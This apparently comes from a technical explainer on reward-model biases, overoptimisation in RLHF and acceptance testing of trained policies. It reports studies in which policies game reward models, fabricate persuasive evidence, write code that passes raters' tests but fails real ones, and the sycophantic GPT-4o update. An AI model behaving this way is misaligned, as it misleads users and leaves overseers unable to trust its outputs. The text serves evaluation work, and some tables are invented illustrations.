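Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on school mathematics. Each test compared an incorrect answer of about 180 words with a correct answer of similar length, or with a verbose correct answer of about 480 words. An older model strongly favored the verbose answers, although it did no better than chance when lengths were similar. Several newer models often preferred the incorrect answer to the verbose correct one. Their developers had trained them on data meant to remove the preference for length and had apparently overcorrected.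 Subtracting points for length would make these newer models worse, so developers need to check the direction of a bias before they correct it.

The edit reduced the bias in both directions. For the older model, the correlation between length and score on RewardBench 2 fell from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy across the five models fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues describe this as no significant loss, but their test allowed a drop of up to 5 points, which is about the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard.

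When the models chose the best of 64 answers to new mathematics questions, accuracy rose slightly after the edit, from 62.1% to 62.8%. On general prompts, the edit weakened the link between length and score more than an earlier correction that used one formula for all prompts did. But the researchers had to find the direction again from similar prompts for this test, so a single direction may not suit every use.

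#### Hedged answers

All five models also penalized expressions of uncertainty. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%, and they scored confident wrong answers higher than hesitant wrong ones. After the edit, the models usually scored the direct answer higher when they could identify the right answer, and the hedged answer higher when they couldn't.

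A related test added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers and measured whether the model's preferred level matched its accuracy. At full strength, the edit raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another, apparently because the second model had already been using confidence sensibly and the edit removed this. At half strength, the second model's correlation stayed at 0.35. Developers therefore have to tune the edit for each model.

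#### Why agreement is harder to remove

To test for excessive agreement, Fein and colleagues kept only questions that a reward model could answer correctly, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The five models preferred the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. The edit couldn't reduce this preference without causing other harm, such as making the models less likely to agree when the user was right.

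This fits Bhattacharjee and colleagues' finding that raters often favored agreement with valid claims. A reward model trained on such choices may store agreement and correctness together, in which case removing one would damage the other. A correction would have to depend on whether the user is right, which a single direction for agreement doesn't indicate.

The reward models also gave higher or lower scores to text that resembled the style of particular language models. The correlation averaged only about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some styles. Fein and colleagues consider this another bias that a simple edit is unlikely to fix.

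### Deciding how much to remove

A repair should bring the reward model closer to what people want when they understand the choice, and this may not require removing all of a feature's influence. To check this, a developer can use two sets of matched pairs, one in which the feature is useless and one in which it helps. In this example, the feature is length, and the longer answer adds padding in one set and a safety warning that the reader needs in the other. The figures are invented, and the last three columns show the reward model's average prediction.

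| What the longer version adds | People who prefer it | Before repair | After subtracting length | After counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | 35% | 60% | 38% | 39% |
| A needed warning | 85% | 87% | 64% | 84% |

Both repairs fix the padding problem, but subtracting length also makes the model score warnings too low. The two repairs would have scored about equally on a test with padding alone.

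The developer should set the temperature after choosing a repair, because repairs change the score gaps and would make a temperature fitted earlier wrong. Fein and colleagues found that their edits generally narrowed the average gap between chosen and rejected answers.

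## Testing the reward model after a policy has been trained on it

A reward model can agree with people on held-out pairs and still train a bad policy. Held-out pairs contain answers collected before the policy's training began. During training, the policy writes new answers, and training pushes it towards the ones that score highest. These include both very good answers and answers whose scores are too high.

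### Picking the best of 16 answers

Suppose a reward model's score for an answer is the answer's true quality plus an unrelated error, and each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This model picks the better of two random answers 75% of the time. If the policy writes 16 answers to one prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, that answer's score averages 2.5, but its true quality averages only 1.25.

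The variance of the scores is the variance of quality plus the variance of error, 1 + 1 = 2, so their standard deviation is 1.41. The highest of 16 values from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's score averages 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.5. Quality and error vary equally, so each contributes half of that average. The error therefore averages 1.25 among the winners, compared with 0 across all answers.

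A less accurate reward model gives the winner a higher score. If the errors had a standard deviation of 2, the winner's score would average 3.9, but its quality would average only 0.79. A high score at the end of training is therefore not evidence that the policy is good.

In this example, picking the winner still helps, because an average answer has a quality of 0. Real quality can fall if a few answers have very large errors. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a trick, such as an invented statistic, that gives it a score of 10 when its true quality is −3:

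| Answers to choose from | Winner's score, no tricks | Winner's quality, no tricks | Winner's quality, one trick per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 1.18 |
| 64 | 3.3 | 1.66 | 1.37 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.29 | −1.05 |

The trick appears in only 0.2% of random pairs, so it would hardly change the reward model's accuracy on a held-out test. But when the developer uses the reward model to pick the best of 1,000 answers, an answer with the trick wins most of the time. Reinforcement learning is riskier, because a policy that has found the trick once can learn to use it in every answer.

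### How far a developer can push

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead. They had it label 100,000 pairs, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and then used the gold model to grade the answers that the smaller models favored.

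They measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point by the KL divergence, which is 0 when two policies give every answer the same probability. For picking the best of n answers, it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.84 for 16 answers. With d as the square root of the divergence, the gold scores followed two formulas:

best of n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

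Here α describes the early gains and β describes how quickly the reward model's errors reduce them. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.2 for β, the answer the reward model picks from 16 has a gold score of 0.99. The gold score peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 answers and falls to 1.16 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it predicted the results for up to 60,000.

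Larger reward models and more training data gave better gold scores, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Larger policies gained less from training but didn't overoptimise more. Penalising the policy for moving away from the starting model had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings, but it suggests that a penalty can't make up for a poor reward model.

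The main weakness is that no people judged the answers. If the gold model and the smaller models both give long answers higher scores, the test counts padding as real quality. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) notes that nearly all earlier studies relied on synthetic judges because human evaluation is expensive and too slow to follow a training run.

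*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the overoptimisation formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. The study used GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality. Correcting for length didn't prevent overoptimisation in these experiments and may have made it worse.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the possible gain depends on the amount of preference data. In their theory, the limit is roughly:

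largest gain = σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(p × M))

σ is the spread of true quality between answers, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Suppose p is 1 in 1,000 and the developer has 100,000 comparisons. Then log(p × M) is 4.6, the limit is 3.0σ, and allowing a divergence above 4.6 can't raise it. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the limit by only 22%, to 3.7σ.

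Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted shape with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and found that the shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation. But p is hard to measure for a real product, so developers can't use the formula to calculate when to stop training. They have to save copies of the policy during training and test them.

### Policies that mislead their raters

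If the reward model has learned its raters' weaknesses, a policy that exploits the reward model may fool the raters too. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with human raters on two tasks. In the first, the policy read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (roughly 4,000 words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Raters could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, the policy wrote a program, and raters had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, during which they could run it and write their own tests.

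The researchers knew the right answers, so they could count how often raters approved wrong ones. To keep the comparison fair, they counted only the questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | Source of the reward | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training | Change in approval of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
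| Questions | Reward model trained on Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming | Two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

The policies became hardly any more accurate. The raters didn't put in less effort either. They used the full three minutes on the questions in both conditions, and on the programs they spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

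Before training, the policy's arguments sometimes started out supporting one answer and ended up supporting the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its fabricated evidence was more believable. Its programs also became harder to read, so raters relied on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. In one example, the trained policy's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests, while the untrained policy's program passed 58.3% of the official tests.

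When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and the policy misled raters far less often. This suggests that the cause was the flawed rewards rather than reinforcement learning itself.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the study's code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human feedback gives a policy an incentive to mislead people.

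Their objection is to how Wen and colleagues trained the policies, so the table can't show how often ordinary training produces this failure. It is still evidence that raters can unknowingly approve many more wrong answers from one policy than from another. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern in another setting. After RLHF, more than 80% of answers received the top rating for satisfaction, but the policy also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and true statements chosen to mislead.

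#### Why more ratings don't help

Suppose the old and new policies each answer half of a set of questions correctly, and raters approve 80% of the correct answers from either. They approve 40% of the old policy's wrong answers and 65% of the new policy's. Overall approval rises from 60% to 72.5%, although the new policy is no more accurate. More ratings from the same raters wouldn't reveal this, and a reward model retrained on those ratings would learn to reward the misleading answers.

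Developers can spot the problem immediately on questions with known answers, because they can look at the wrong answers separately. Such questions can also help during training. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy was trained on an AI evaluator's judgements of its solutions. After long training, its accuracy collapsed while its reward kept rising, because it had learned to get approval for incorrect solutions. Giving the evaluator the right answers to only 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse.

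Arithmetic problems, questions about documented facts and many programming tasks have known answers, but requests for advice about a quarrel do not. A policy could be accurate wherever there are known answers and flatter users everywhere else, so developers also need expert review and tests for particular biases.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy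 in check.

Before the release, the new model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small number of users who were given access seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, though they didn't specifically report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although the company had discussed the risk for some time and Sharma and colleagues had published their tests in 2023.

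OpenAI weighed the testers' doubts against the positive results and released the update. It concluded by Sunday, April 27, that the model needed changing, and it revised the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The trial with users was a weak check because it measured some of the same things the training had rewarded. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a policy that had learned to earn thumbs-up ratings would do well. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days before the longer account, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. A user may give a thumbs-up to a response that calls a rash decision brave, and that rating stays in the data even if the user regrets the decision a month later.

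OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block releases over problems of personality, reliability or deception, even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and, for some releases, to let volunteers try the model first. The posts contain no measurements of the sycophancy and don't show how much each change contributed to it, so the episode is better evidence about the release process than about thumbs-up data.

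### What reward-model benchmarks predict

Training a policy takes much more compute than scoring a reward model on a benchmark, so developers would like the benchmark score to predict how good the policy will be. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, tested whether it does for both common uses of a reward model. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety.

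Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of the answers the models picked as the best of 16. However, most of the quality tests used questions with right answers, so the result is weaker evidence about tone or taste.

For reinforcement learning, the benchmark only helped to identify poor reward models. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models, starting from a policy that averaged 54.1 on a set of standard tests. Decent reward models, with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5, all produced policies that averaged near 60. But some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy, because they came from a different base model than the policy did. Training the reward model on different kinds of prompts than the policy also did harm. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend applying the method behind a successful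 reward model to one's own base model, rather than downloading the finished reward model.

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) also reported a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained on it. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with results after training. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) claims a much higher correlation than other benchmarks for judging answers by individual users' preferences, but its creators made the comparison themselves.

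Accuracy leaves out several things that matter in training, including how far apart the scores are. If a reward model scores two answers 2.00 and 2.01, the ranking may be correct, but the policy will learn very slowly from such a small difference. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a more accurate reward model can therefore train a policy less effectively than a less accurate one. The spread of scores depends on the answers a policy writes, so a reward model can work well for one policy and badly for another.

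Accuracy also counts every mistake equally, even though misranking two mediocre answers may do no harm and overrating a trick that the policy can repeat may ruin the training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) gives more weight to harmful mistakes. This usually made the measure correlate better with the policy's performance, though the correlation was sometimes still weak. In Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise its score by writing longer answers, while answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model. How easily a policy could exploit the reward model mattered more than the reward model's RewardBench score.

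#### Right choices for the wrong reasons

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, give a striking example with two reward models that write out their reasons before choosing an answer:

| | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| Correct choices with poor reasons, HelpSteer3 | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| Correct choices with poor reasons, RewardBench 2 | 20.1% | 36.7% |
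| Policy trained with it | Kept improving | Collapsed |

The reward rose steadily in both training runs, so neither the reward nor the benchmarks showed a problem. Lai and colleagues suggest that the policy exploited the reward model's poor reasons for its judgements. For example, when a user says their presentation went badly, a reward model might correctly prefer a sympathetic reply, but only because that reply contains a bulleted list. A policy trained on that judgement would learn to write lists.

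Checking the reasons is a promising test, but results from two reward models can't establish that poor reasons caused the collapse, and the reason a model writes may not be what determined its choice. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, whose own reasons scored by far the best, also wrote the reference reasons and judged whether the others matched them. Its score may partly reflect a bias toward its own way of judging. The test doesn't apply to ordinary reward models, which produce only a number.

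### An acceptance test

Benchmarks can rule out poor reward models before training, but developers need evidence from a policy's own answers to decide whether to release it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns developers never to evaluate a policy only with the reward model that trained it. The following test compares a new policy with the one already in use. Before seeing any results, the developer writes down which ones would stop the release, because a bad result is tempting to explain away once the launch date is close.

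1. **Collect new answers.** Both policies answer 3,000 prompts that nobody has used for training. For 1,000 of these, the developer knows the right answer. The developer also saves answers from several earlier points in the new policy's training.
2. **Recruit new raters.** 200 people who didn't label the training data compare the two policies' answers to the other 2,000 prompts. The answers are in random order, and the raters don't know which policy wrote which.
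3. **Check the known answers.** The developer counts how many answers are right, then asks raters to judge a mixture of right and wrong ones. The comparison of wrong answers should cover only questions that both policies get wrong, as in Wen and colleagues' study. Otherwise, a policy that had stopped making obvious mistakes would look more misleading, because only its subtle mistakes would be left.
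4. **Have experts review a random sample.** They judge 400 of the 2,000 pairs, including pairs on which ordinary raters would all agree, and report any dangerous errors. The developer can use the same sample to correct the ordinary raters' average.
5. **Test for each known bias.** For agreement, the policies answer the same questions with and without a wrong suggestion from the user. For length, the developer looks separately at pairs in which both answers are about equally long. Matched pairs made from the new policy's answers show whether the reward model overrates confidence, jargon or formatting.
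6. **Let people use the policy.** Experienced testers hold long conversations with it and can block the release until somebody has investigated their concerns. Lambert notes that too much RLHF can make a model feel worse, for example more rigid or wordy, even when no measurement shows a problem.

In this invented example, the testers had no concerns. The ranges are 95% margins of error, and a developer would choose the limits to suit the product.

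| Test | Result | What stops the release | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| New raters prefer the new policy | 58% (56% to 60%) | A range that reaches 50% | Pass |
| The same, for answers of similar length | 51% (47% to 55%) | A range that reaches 45% | Pass |
| Right answers to known questions | 70% before, 69% now (−3 to +1 points) | A possible fall of 5 points | Pass |
| Wrong answers that raters approve | 35% before, 52% now (+8 to +26 points) | Any clear rise | Stop |
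| Experts prefer the new policy | 47% (42% to 52%) | A range that reaches 45% | Stop |
| Dangerous errors in the expert sample | None in 400 | Any | Pass |
| Policy adopts the user's wrong suggestion | 12% before, 13% now (−3 to +5 points) | A possible rise of 10 points | Pass |

Most of the new policy's advantage in the top row disappears when the answers are equally long, and raters now miss many more of its mistakes. A developer who looked only at that row would overlook both problems and release the policy. The experts' result stops the release because the sample is too small to rule out a clear preference for the old policy, so more reviews might reverse that outcome. Finding no dangerous errors in 400 answers is still consistent with a rate of up to about 0.75%, or 7,500 in a million answers.

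Each stopping result should count on its own. If the developer averaged all the rows, popularity with raters could outweigh the approved mistakes, much as the positive user trial outweighed the testers' doubts at OpenAI.

The saved answers show when the training went wrong. Here new raters judged 2,000 pairs at each point:

| Share of training completed | Reward model's predicted win rate over the old policy | New raters' actual preference for the new policy |
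|---|---|---|
| 25% | 60% | 57% |
| 50% | 73% | 62% |
| 100% | 86% | 58% |

The reward model was nearly right at first, but it became increasingly overconfident as the policy found answers that the reward model overrated. The policy from halfway through training is a better candidate for release, but it also needs the full test, because raters' preferences can't show whether it misleads them too.

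If that version fails too, the developer needs to improve the reward model with labels for the new policy's answers. These labels should come from experts and known answers wherever the ordinary raters were misled. The next acceptance test needs new questions, since a policy or reward model that has learned from the old ones could pass without improving on anything else.
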